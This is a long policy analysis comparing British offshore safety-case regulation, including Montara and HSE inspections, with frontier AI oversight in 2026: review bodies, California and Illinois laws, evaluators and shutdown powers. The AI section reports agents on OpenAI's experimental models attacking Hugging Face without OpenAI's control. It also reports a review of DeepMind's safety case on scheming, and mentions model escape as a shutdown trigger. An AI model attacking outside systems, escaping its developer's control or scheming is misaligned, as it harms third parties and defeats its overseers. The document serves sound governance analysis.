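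A suspended well needs barriers to stop oil and gas from rising. *Report of the Montara Commission of Inquiry* (Borthwick, 2010) found that the main barrier in H1 was cement at the bottom of a steel casing, but the cementing had gone badly and fluid had probably spoiled the cement. PTTEP recorded the trouble in its daily drilling reports, yet it suspended the well in March 2009 without the pressure test of the cement that its own standards required. It also installed only one of the two caps it had planned as back-up. The caps were designed mainly to prevent corrosion, and their manufacturer told the inquiry that they were not intended to hold back a blowout.

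When the crew returned in August, they found the other cap missing and the exposed threads corroded. They took off the remaining cap to clean the threads, and a manager decided not to put it back. The well blew out 15 hours later.

The department had already made two poor decisions. When PTTEP asked to use the caps in place of a cement plug, the department gave preliminary approval in 30 minutes, although it had no real experience with such caps. In July 2009 it approved a drilling programme that would leave H1 open to the air for at least 36 hours with only one permanent barrier. Regulators in Victoria and Western Australia told the inquiry that they would probably not have approved that programme.

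The department's formal approval was bad, but it is much less clear that PTTEP relied on it. An operator relying on its regulator's judgement would presumably have done what the regulator had agreed to. PTTEP left out a cap that the department required, and did not tell the department when it discovered the omission or when it removed the other cap. Borthwick thought that the blowout would probably not have happened if the company had followed its own standards and the approvals it was given.

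The July approval might have encouraged managers to think that one barrier was enough, which would be the kind of reliance the Robens committee had in mind. But the approval cannot explain why the company skipped the cement test, because that happened four months earlier.

Borthwick was blunter about the relationship as a whole, describing it as "far too comfortable". He thought that PTTEP had treated the department as a soft touch, and he named the department's minimalist oversight as one contributory factor in the company's lax standards. His judgement deserves some weight because he had questioned both sides. However, he blamed the weak oversight rather than the operator's need for approval. The department might have made PTTEP more careful if it had used the same powers to ask hard questions about the cement.

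PTTEP's own problems were also enough to make it careless under almost any regulator. Its well standards were generic and ambiguous, its senior staff had little experience of drilling wells in batches, and information got lost between shifts and between the rig and the shore. Borthwick thought the prevailing attitude was to get the job done without delay. None of the five Montara wells met the company's own standards.

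The regulator's loss of vigilance is easier to establish. The department had in effect one person on the task, and it considered PTTEP a good operator. It defended its approach by arguing that the law gave industry flexibility and in return put the onus on it to operate responsibly. Borthwick called the approach a profound misunderstanding of a regulator's job when the law sets objectives and leaves the method to the operator. He thought that under such a system the regulator had to do more to probe and monitor what it had approved.

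The Northern Territory Government rejected this. In its *Northern Territory Submissions on Chapter 3 of the Draft Report* (2010), it complained that one finding was prejudicial and too broad to identify any particular shortcoming. It is right that hindsight makes an approval look worse, but the other regulators' reaction to the drilling programme suggests that a competent assessor could have seen the problem beforehand.

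After Montara, Australia kept its objective-based system but gave a single national regulator, NOPSEMA, oversight of offshore safety, well integrity and environmental management. Australian Government (2022) described continuous improvement by governments, regulators and industry since the inquiry. Like Haddon-Cave, Borthwick had recommended a stronger outside reviewer but insisted that primary responsibility belonged to the operator.

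### What inspectors found on North Sea platforms

Inquiries only examine operators whose safety measures have failed. Between 2004 and 2007, in Key Programme 3 (KP3), HSE inspected offshore installations whether or not they had suffered a major accident. The programme focused on "asset integrity", which HSE's *Key programme final reports* defines as the ability of an asset to do its job effectively and efficiently while protecting health, safety and the environment. Inspectors checked whether operators were maintaining valves, fire pumps, structures and other safety-critical equipment.

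Three inspectors, usually two specialists from different disciplines and a general inspector, scored each topic red for a major failing, amber for an isolated failure or incomplete system, and green for compliance. According to HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3*, a committee later reviewed the reports and gave each installation an overall colour for each topic. Some tests covered the equipment itself, such as whether an emergency shutdown valve worked, so the scores did not depend only on what managers claimed.

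The programme reached nearly 100 installations, according to Offshore's *Operators rebuked over safety procedures* (2007). The results were bad:

- On nearly 60 per cent of installations, the physical state of the plant fell short of the desired standard, as Offshore Technology reported.
- HSE found backlogs of 26,000 hours of non-routine maintenance, according to SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009). That is about a year's work for 14 people.
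- Many senior managers did not give maintenance enough priority or make adequate use of the information they had about the state of their equipment.

All of these installations needed an accepted safety case to operate. KP3 therefore shows that the regulator's acceptance did not prevent operators, on a large scale, from failing to maintain some of the equipment on which their safety cases relied.

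It is harder to say whether acceptance contributed. Drilling Contractor's *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity* attributes a general decline in the condition of structures and equipment to low oil prices and cost-cutting in the 1990s, which led companies to employ fewer people offshore and so do less maintenance. Many installations were also at or beyond their design life. HSE was accepting the first safety cases in the same decade, so the timing fits either explanation, but pressure to save money can lead a company to postpone repairs without any encouragement from a regulator.

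Steve Walker of HSE told Offshore Technology that some installations were good, but that he was concerned about the variation between companies and even within them. Acceptance alone cannot explain that variation, because every installation had an accepted safety case. Acceptance might still have affected some managers more than others, for example those with less money or a higher opinion of HSE, but KP3 was not designed to test this.

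Taf Powell reported in the article that people across the industry poorly understood how degraded equipment outside the safety-critical category could affect the control of a major accident. This looks more like ignorance than reliance on the regulator, because an engineer who does not know that a component matters will neglect it whether or not the regulator has accepted the safety case.

In July 2008, on the 20th anniversary of Piper Alpha, the government asked HSE to review the industry's progress. SHP reported that the 2009 follow-up found good progress in improving the plant, though HSE wanted more work to maintain it. Operators made these improvements without any change in the rules on acceptance. Inspection, publicity and the prospect of another review were apparently enough to make them carry out repairs, although high oil prices for most of that time had also given the companies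 more money.

Concerns remained after this improvement. HSE ran another programme, on ageing installations, from 2011 to 2013 and identified both strengths and areas that needed more attention, according to its *Ageing and life extension of offshore installations*. Offshore Engineer (2016) reported that the maintenance backlog had been rising since 2009. In November 2014, HSE served a notice on BP over its Bruce platform, where the company had allegedly not considered the cumulative effect of a huge backlog on safety. But some people in the industry thought the backlog had grown because companies were paying more attention to asset integrity. A growing backlog can therefore mean either that a company is neglecting repairs or that it is finding more faults.

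### Evidence that the regime made operators safer

The early evaluations of the offshore safety case rules were too early or too broad to show whether acceptance made operators less careful. HSE published an interim evaluation of the 1992 Regulations in 1995, when it was still accepting the first cases. It could examine what operators had learned and changed while preparing their safety cases, but not whether they became less careful over the following ten years. The consultancy AUPEC evaluated the wider offshore regime for HSE in 1999. By then separate regulations on fire and explosion, management and well design had also come into force, so even a clear improvement would have been hard to attribute to acceptance.

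Operators had made major changes before any regulator accepted a safety case. Regulations in 1989 required them to fit emergency valves to pipelines, and many began formal studies of fire and explosion without waiting for Lord Cullen's report. Piper Alpha must also have frightened many managers. Anyone who simply compared the North Sea before and after 1992 would credit acceptance with all of this.

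Leaks provide better data than deaths because they are more common and can lead to a disaster. HSE has kept a database of offshore hydrocarbon releases since October 1992. It recorded more than 100 major and significant releases a year at the end of the 1990s and 61 in 2008/09. One would not expect this fall if acceptance had made operators steadily less careful. But the fall may have other causes. North Sea production fell after peaking in 1999, and in 2000 and 2001 HSE investigated every reported release as part of a campaign to reduce them.

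The number then rose to 85 in 2009/10. In response, the industry set a target of halving releases in three years and nearly met it. Every installation had an accepted safety case throughout. Attention from managers and inspectors can evidently change the leak rate greatly while acceptance stays the same, so any effect of acceptance would be hard to detect in the annual totals.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewed the evidence on safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She found that most papers either expressed opinions or explained how to prepare a safety case, and that nobody had carefully compared safety cases with other forms of regulation. She concluded that there was no real evidence that one type of regulation worked better than another. She was criticizing people who promote safety cases,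 but her point applies equally to those who think that acceptance makes operators complacent.

Leveson worried most about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. If a company asks its engineers to show that a platform is safe, they may collect evidence that it is and overlook the misplaced cable. She wanted engineers to look for ways a system could be unsafe. Nimrod fits this explanation well. But the bias begins when someone starts writing the safety case, so it would affect an operator even if the regulator made no decision about the document.

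Drew Rae and Rob Alexander described a related problem in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017). Some safety work makes people more confident without telling them much about whether the system is safe, and they identified examples in past accidents. A review that nobody carries out properly is a clear case. Their examples show that this happens, but not how often, or whether a regulator's acceptance produces more false confidence than an internal audit does. As of 2026, no controlled comparison of operators with and without formal acceptance seems to have appeared since.

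### How strong the evidence is

| Case | What official or internal sign-off there was | Evidence that the operator relied on it | Main rival explanation for poor checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimrod | Sign-off by the project team, with the adviser's support | Moderate: people treated unfinished work as complete | They already thought the aircraft was safe, and money was short |
| Ladbroke Grove | Accepted safety cases, but no approval of the new signalling | Weak: the better evidence is that inspectors relied on the companies | Weak management of a known problem |
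| Montara | Approved well plans and drilling programme | Weak: the operator ignored parts of what it had agreed | Incompetence and haste |
| KP3 | Accepted safety cases on all installations | None either way | Low oil prices, staff cuts and ageing plant |

The cases show that formal acceptance does not guarantee vigilance, that a reviewer can approve a seriously defective argument, and that regulators sometimes trust operators too much. They are consistent with the claim that acceptance makes operators less careful, but they do not establish it, because an operator that was careless from the start would also pass a weak review and later have an accident.

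Montara provides the most direct support for a causal link, because Borthwick blamed part of the laxity of the operator, PTTEP, on its regulator. Even so, given how PTTEP treated its own standards, it is hard to believe that it would have tested more cement if it had needed no approval.

Old records may allow a better comparison. The 1992 Regulations gave existing installations until November 1995 to get their safety cases accepted, and HSE accepted them over about two years, so some platforms had acceptance while similar ones were still waiting. A researcher could compare leaks on each platform before and after its acceptance date, using the platforms still waiting to account for changes in oil prices, weather and general anxiety about safety. HSE's database covers the right years. The result would not be conclusive, since HSE probably did not choose the order at random and operators were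 getting better at reporting leaks, but it would be more informative than evidence from another accident.

Leaks are only an indirect measure of operators' vigilance. The independent verifiers who examine safety-critical equipment could provide a more direct one. Suppose verifiers find 20 flaws on a group of platforms, and the operators' records show that the operators had already found 18 of them. If verifiers are no more likely to notice flaws that operators catch than flaws they miss, this suggests that operators catch about 90 per cent. If the operators had found only 16 of 20 flaws identified after acceptance, the estimate would fall to 80 per cent, enough to cancel the benefit of a regulator that catches half of what the operator misses.

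Twenty flaws are too few to distinguish such a fall from chance. To have a good chance of detecting it, a study would need roughly 200 flaws from before acceptance and 200 from after, for example two from each of 100 platforms in each period. Obvious flaws are also easier for everyone to find, which would make the operators look better than they are, but this bias matters less if it is about the same in both periods. The researcher would still need platforms that had not yet received acceptance for comparison, because operators also become more or less careful for reasons unrelated to the regulator.

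## What AI review bodies decide and what follows in law

As of early October 2026, no regulator in Britain, the European Union or the United States seems to have the same power over frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems) as HSE has over oil platforms. Several review bodies examine developers' safety claims, but a developer can train and release a model without a favourable finding from any of them.

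An AI developer therefore has less official permission to cite in its defence than an oil company does. But California lawmakers spent about eighteen months on SB 813, a bill that originally would have protected developers from most injury claims if a private reviewer had certified their models. The bill is the clearest attempt so far to make a finding about AI safety shift responsibility away from the developer.

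### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests whether models could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and looks for ways around the developer's safeguards. Developers give it access voluntarily, often before release. It reports to the developer and publishes some of its results. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and said then that the institute would not designate any system as safe or be responsible for a developer's decision to release one.

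This disclaimer is more credible than HSE's similar one about offshore safety cases, because the institute does not decide whether a developer can go ahead.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department's standards agency. It also tests models under voluntary agreements, with an emphasis on national security, and cannot block a release. Two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a draft bill in June 2026 that would expand its role. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, the Center would license private "independent verification organizations". Large developers would have to hire one twice a year to check that they complied with the law and that their safety measures were adequate. The Center could refer problems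 to the Attorney General. These inspections would not be a permission to release a model.

A test result from either institute has no legal effect of its own, but it could be evidence in court. If testers warned a developer that its safeguards were easy to defeat and the developer released the model anyway, an injured person could use the warning to show that the harm was foreseeable. A clean result would be some evidence in the developer's favour, as acceptance of a safety case is for an offshore operator. The institutes themselves face little risk of liability. In Britain, the House of Lords rejected the claim over arsenic in Bangladeshi wells because the geologists did not control the water, and the AI Security Institute likewise does not control the models it tests.

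### The European Commission

The European Commission has much stronger powers. The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce the systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

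These are all powers to intervene. A provider must notify the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, but it does not have to wait for a favourable reply. This resembles the arrangement for safety reports from large chemical plants in Britain. If a provider hears nothing back, it knows only that the Commission has not acted.

The Commission also published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers who sign its chapter on safety and security agree to write a report on each covered model before release, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable, and to give it to the Commission's AI Office. In many cases they must also have outside evaluators test the model. The report resembles a safety case, but it does not require the AI Office's acceptance.

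Signing brings a modest legal benefit. A provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and the Commission may take its commitments into account when setting a fine. But under the Code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Only a formal European standard, once one exists, creates a legal presumption in the provider's favour. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has the same duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

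The Code does not protect a signatory from claims by people its model injures. The revised EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets a court presume that a product was defective if it broke mandatory safety rules, but contains no equivalent presumption that a product was sound because it followed them.

### State laws and the auditor in Illinois

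California's SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, relies on publication. According to the law firm Pillsbury, its main provisions require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report their assessments of catastrophic risk and give whistleblowers an anonymous channel. Developers must also follow their published framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

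California's rule resembles the offshore rule that an operator must carry out the arrangements in its accepted safety case. The developer chooses its own promises and is then legally bound to keep them. In California, though, the promises are binding even though nobody has accepted them. Lawmakers can evidently get this benefit of a safety case regime, an added duty on the operator, without creating a regulator's decision for the operator to rely on.

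New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish how they manage severe risks and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers, but they will not need its approval to release a model.

An earlier version of SB 53 would also have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the Attorney General. Legislators dropped this requirement, and as of July 2026 California had not enacted a law requiring independent audits of AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

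The Illinois legislature went further in May 2026 by passing SB 315. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and Governor Pritzker signalled that he would sign it. It covers developers of large models with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance and give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report. State officials can see the full report, and the developer publishes a summary.

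The auditor assesses compliance, so a developer could pass with a model that later proves dangerous. An auditor in Illinois could check the process and ignore the content, a habit that Haddon-Cave criticised after the Nimrod accident. A serious assessment of internal controls should, however, involve some engineering judgement. In law, the audit adds to the developer's duties. An unfavourable report could lead to enforcement, while a favourable one gives the developer some evidence that it behaved properly.

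### How SB 813 began

On 26 March 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney amended his bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025), to propose a scheme for certifying AI. The state's Attorney General would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to audit developers and certify that they had exercised heightened care and followed best practice. Under section 8898.4, proof that the model was certified at the time would be a defence to claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

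The bill's supporters thought that a lower risk of lawsuits would encourage investment and lead more developers to take care. Their argument has some merit, because certification was voluntary, so developers needed a reason to seek it, and a certifier could withdraw it from a developer whose standards slipped. It would also count in the scheme's favour if an auditor found a flaw at a developer that would otherwise not have been audited.

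*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee staff's analysis for an April hearing, called the bill's protection "near total immunity". Anybody a victim might sue could raise the defence, including companies that merely used the certified system. In the analysis's example, a firm buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. One kills a pedestrian, and her family cannot sue the firm or the developer because both were careless but did not mean to kill her.

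The committee's staff also noticed that the bill would have discouraged companies from looking for flaws in certified systems, an effect that goes beyond ordinary moral hazard. A company that investigated might find a danger, and evidence that it knew of the danger might help a victim prove intentional misconduct, so not investigating would be legally safer.

This was a prediction, since nobody had tried the scheme. Companies would still have had their reputations to protect. The certifiers might also have been strict, but the staff had reasons to doubt it. Certifiers would compete for customers and might win them by lowering their standards. Critics say this happens with the notified bodies that European manufacturers choose and pay. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, told the committee that only a handful of bodies, itself included, were likely to qualify.

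### From a defence to a piece of evidence

McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a "rebuttable presumption". If a certified model injured somebody, the court would presume its developer had taken due care, unless admissible evidence indicated otherwise. Companies that used the model lost their protection altogether.

The new wording would probably have given developers only a weak advantage, though it sounds like a strong one. In a negligence claim the victim already has to prove that the defendant was careless. The presumption of due care also seems to have been of a kind that, under California's law of evidence, stops applying as soon as the other side produces contrary evidence. A victim with any evidence of carelessness would therefore have been in roughly the same position as without the presumption. It would have mattered more if she had no such evidence and asked the court to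 infer carelessness from the accident itself. A claim that the product was defective does not always depend on carelessness, so the presumption might not have affected it at all.

By 5 January 2026 the bill no longer contained the presumption either. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) described a bill that still provided for certification, now by independent verification organizations under a new state commission, but gave certified developers no advantage in court. The analysis still mentioned the presumption in its estimate of the cost to the courts, apparently in text left over from the year before. The Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 7.

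Legislators in the Assembly changed both the reviewers' task and the standards they would use. One of the July amendments dealt with what an audit would mean in a lawsuit. On 24 August, legislators removed the commission and its planned standards from the bill and stated that no developer had to undergo an audit. The governor signed the bill on 9 September.

| Version | What the reviewer does | What a developer gains if somebody sues |
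|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certifies that a developer exercised heightened care | A complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Certifies particular models and applications | A presumption of reasonable care, which contrary evidence can overcome |
| January 2026 | Certifies models and applications that meet its requirements | Nothing specific |
| July 2026, with the committee's amendments | Assesses systems against state standards | An audit is relevant evidence but not conclusive |
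| September 2026, as signed | Audits the internal controls a developer needs to comply with state law | The same |

Suppose a certified AI system recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, a hospital follows the advice without checking it, and a patient is badly hurt. Under the first version, the patient would have lost against both the developer and the hospital, however careless they had been. Under the second, she could have sued the hospital as usual, and could have overcome the presumption in the developer's favor with evidence such as an email showing that it had skipped a test. Under the law as signed, the developer can tell the jury that an auditor examined its controls, and the jury decides how much that matters.

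### Whether certification now moves any liability

The law California enacted does not shift responsibility from the developer to the regulator, because it does not provide for certifying models. The state designates the reviewer as competent to assess AI risks, and the reviewer's audit does not change the developer's liability. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nothing in the law amounts to a state endorsement of any AI system, and failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself make anyone liable.

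California's clause on lawsuits makes the fact of an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. A court would probably have considered the audit anyway, so the clause mainly rules out the argument that passing an audit settles the matter. The British offshore regulations don't address this explicitly, so a lawyer has to infer that acceptance of a safety case doesn't settle liability either. An audit could also hurt a developer that ignored the auditor's warning about a weakness, because the victim could use the report as evidence.

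In *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a letter sent two weeks before the governor signed the bill, the Business Software Alliance objected to this clause. The trade association, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, argued that companies would feel they had to buy audits as a defence against lawsuits, even though the law called them voluntary. It wanted a provision that the absence of an audit could not by itself establish negligence, but the legislature did not add one.

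The association has an interest in fewer audits, but it is probably right that developers would feel pressure to get them. If having an audit is relevant in a lawsuit, the victim's lawyer will ask a developer without one why it had none. Whether this pressure does any good depends on which audits developers choose. A developer that wants evidence to show a jury may choose an audit that is easy to explain in court over one that is likely to find problems.

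The association also warned that designation by the state could itself "convey credibility to customers, courts, and the public". It would be a mistake to treat designation as an endorsement of a developer's model, because the state has examined only the auditor, and the auditor has examined only some of the developer's controls. Legislators required the state to publish a prominent notice that its criteria do not endorse any model. HSE gives a similar warning, but people in the oil industry still talk about "approved" safety cases.

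An auditor who misses a danger might in theory become liable alongside the developer, which would add a responsible party. SB 813 does not settle whether that would happen. In *Bily v Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court held that a firm auditing a company's accounts generally owes a duty of care only to its client, not to investors who read its report. Those investors had lost money, and a court might be more sympathetic to someone physically injured, as the English Court of Appeal was to the passenger in the home-built aircraft.

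### Who reviews the auditors

The governor signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day, which regulates auditors rather than developers. The state must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits covered by the law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must give its client a signed report and must not have a financial interest that would impair its independence. The state can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer it to the Attorney General.

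Trade bodies had argued that California could not sensibly require audits while hardly any qualified auditors existed and nothing held them to professional standards. The register partly addresses this objection, but legislators weakened it in later drafts. Earlier versions barred an auditor from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bans seeking or accepting such a job only while the auditor is taking part in the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the developer soon afterwards has a reason to soften criticism of its controls.

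Under SB 813, the state must have criteria for choosing verification organizations by 1 January 2028. These organizations may charge market-rate fees to the companies they assess, but the fees may not depend on the result. This removes the most direct conflict of interest. Developers can still choose a more lenient verifier, however, which was a concern for critics of the bill's first version.

### Promises without a statute

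In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing third-party evaluators inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to doing so, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

Anthropic had already proposed legal requirements for independent evaluators in a framework published in June, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced in part. An evaluator would see the developer's full risk report, test its most capable models and question its staff. The evaluator would then publish a review saying whether the report was rigorous and whether the evaluator agreed with its main conclusions. If embedded evaluators work on similar terms, they will publish an opinion, and the company will still decide what to do about it.

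Amodei has asked for more than that. In another June essay, he compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted the law to block or reverse the release of models that failed high safety standards. Developers would then need legal permission to release a model, a requirement only lawmakers could create. A developer can agree by contract to wait for an evaluator's approval, but it can usually renegotiate the contract.

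On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court as a law. Both it and the pledge on evaluators carry some legal weight, because American regulators sometimes treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice. But an auditor who disapproved of a model would have no statutory power to stop it.

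Here is the position of each body or law in early October 2026.

| Body or law | What it examines | What it issues | Needed to train or release a model? | What it does not vouch for | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Test results | No | That a model is safe | None of its own; may be evidence |
| US CAISI | Capabilities and security risks | Test results | No | That a model is safe to release | None of its own; may be evidence |
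| European Commission | Compliance with the AI Act | Requests, orders and fines | No, but it can order a withdrawal | That a model it has left alone complies | Binding on the provider |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Published frameworks and reports to the state | No safety finding before release | No | Any developer's framework | Penalties for breaking the law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance and internal controls | Annual audit report | No | That a model is safe | Can support enforcement |
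| California SB 813 | Auditors' expertise; designated auditors may examine developers' controls | Designation of the auditor | No | Any AI system or model | An audit is relevant, not conclusive |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors' details and conduct | Registration | No | Any AI system or model | Auditors must register from 2029 |
| Embedded evaluators | Risk reports, models and safeguards, if they follow Anthropic's June framework | A published review, on the same terms | No | Depends on the agreement | None by statute |
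| White House accord | Apparently, the company's internal controls | Depends on the auditor's terms | No | Depends on the auditor's terms | None by statute |

### Safety cases for training runs

Most of these reviews concern models that a developer has released or is about to release. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed moving the decision earlier, by requiring a safety case before a frontier training run could continue. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers should be able to explain why a system was safe enough to develop, which includes training, as well as to release. The usual definition of a safety case, also given in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), mentions only whether a system is safe enough to deploy.

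In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI linked the growing risks to an incident involving its own systems and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the most serious level of cyber capability in the company's safety policy. It paused part of its training for two weeks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, it also held back its largest planned run while it looked for "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model would behave as intended.

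OpenAI's hold resembles a hold point in British nuclear regulation, but OpenAI set the hold, collected the evidence and judged for itself whether it was sufficient. EDF needed ONR's agreement to restart its reactor at Hunterston B.

The most important question about the proposal is therefore who would accept the safety cases, and no public body in the United States now has the legal authority to do so. OpenAI also promised in September to slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, but the company itself would judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. If a law required a safety case but let the developer accept its own, the developer would have to write down its reasoning, which has some value. Responsibility could not move to a regulator, however, because no regulator would have decided anything. If CAISI had to accept each case, the arrangement would be much more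 like the offshore one, and developers could point to an official who had read their argument and let them proceed. A licensed private firm would fall somewhere between the two. The developer would pay it, and it might owe a duty to the public.

### When the evaluator makes the mistake

An outside evaluator can also cause harm directly, because testing a capable model may be dangerous. Meta blamed one of the 2026 testing incidents on a misconfiguration by Irregular, a security company it had contracted to run evaluations.

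Meta could be right about the mistake and still be partly responsible for the result. Under British safety law, a contractor's failure seldom excuses the company that hired it. The jury convicted Exolum even though its contractors were digging at the leaking pipe.

American law makes it easier for a developer to avoid liability for its evaluator's mistakes. A company is not usually liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, although courts make exceptions for especially dangerous work. The company can also be liable for its own carelessness in choosing the contractor or in what it hands over. The argument between a developer and its evaluator could therefore decide who pays a victim, subject to any cost-sharing terms in their contract.

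None of the laws and promises in the table clearly settles such a dispute. They mostly treat the evaluator as someone who examines and reports on the developer's work. But a firm that connects a powerful model to a network and starts a test is operating something hazardous, and while the test runs, its position is closer to that of the contractor with the digger than to that of the HSE assessor.

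## Whether the duty holder principle can work for AI

HSE can accept a safety case without taking over the operator's responsibility because other rules bind the operator whatever HSE decides. At least six conditions make this possible:

- The operator owes a general safety duty that exists before anyone writes a safety case.
- Courts apply a standard, what is reasonably practicable, that does not depend on the regulator's decision.
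- The operator knows its own plant better than the regulator does.
- Inspectors keep checking after acceptance.
- The regulator can withdraw its permission.
- Penalties are large enough to change what a company does.

Lawmakers could copy regulatory acceptance of safety cases into an AI bill in one clause, but it would be harder to reproduce the conditions that the duty holder principle depends on, which frontier developers meet unevenly.

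### What developers know and what inspectors can see

California's SB 53 is based on the assumption that developers know their own systems best. It relies on the companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management, and lets government bodies verify their claims (Ziosi et al., 2026, *Trust but Verify*). This is close to the offshore arrangement.

An oil company can find a misplaced cable by tracing it, but an AI developer has to infer a dangerous tendency in a model from tests. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI still knew far more than any regulator about which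 models were running and with what safeguards. The condition that the duty holder knows more than the regulator is therefore met, but the duty holder may still not know enough.

It can also be unclear who the operator is. Offshore, HSE generally holds a single duty holder responsible for each installation's safety case. With AI, one company may train a model, another may connect it to software tools and a hospital may use the result. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can run altered copies. A safety case law could make the developer the duty holder for training and first release, but it would need separate duties for those who adapt or use the model.

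Staff numbers may not be the main obstacle to inspection. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Six people each worked about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier developers at about five. If each produced three models a year that needed such a review, reviewing them all would take about 60 person-months a year, or five people working full time. By comparison, HSE's offshore division had 108 inspectors in 1992.

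Access and time are scarcer. Barrett's team had little contact with DeepMind and never saw a hazard analysis, if one existed. The review took three months, a long wait for a company under commercial pressure, and it was a single round of reading, without site visits or the team's own tests. The Institute commented on a proposed American framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but would not let it block them. A developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute concluded that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI's staff could keep up.

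### Withdrawal and penalties

In November 2026 an expert group advised California to adopt mandatory standards, independent verification from training to deployment, and a power to shut down models in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). To order a shutdown, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could then challenge it in court. The state has no such power until the legislature acts.

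Anthropic's draft federal bill is narrower. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model. It could ask only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape would cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

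Both proposals differ from the offshore rules in what justifies a shutdown. HSE can keep a platform shut because the measures in its safety case are insufficient, even if nobody expects an explosion soon. Under either AI proposal, a reviewer who found a serious gap in a developer's argument, but no sign of imminent catastrophe, could not get the model stopped, so the developer would have less reason to keep its safety case sound. No order can recall every copy of a model once the developer has published its weights.

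Penalties under SB 53 are also weak, at no more than $1 million a violation. The law's main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so the maximum penalty for each violation is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. British courts have not fined oil companies enormous sums either, but HSE can stop an operator's production by shutting down its platform, and the operator's managers can go to prison.

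### A standard nobody has settled

The British test of reasonable practicability could apply to AI, but it needs estimates that hardly anyone can make yet. Suppose a monitoring system costs £10 million and might prevent a disaster that would do £10 billion of harm. With gross disproportion set at three times the benefit, the developer must buy the system if it reduces the chance of disaster by at least one in 3,000. One expert might think the reduction is one in 1,000, which would make the system compulsory, while another might think it is one in 100,000, which would excuse the developer. Offshore engineers have decades of leak records to narrow such disagreements.

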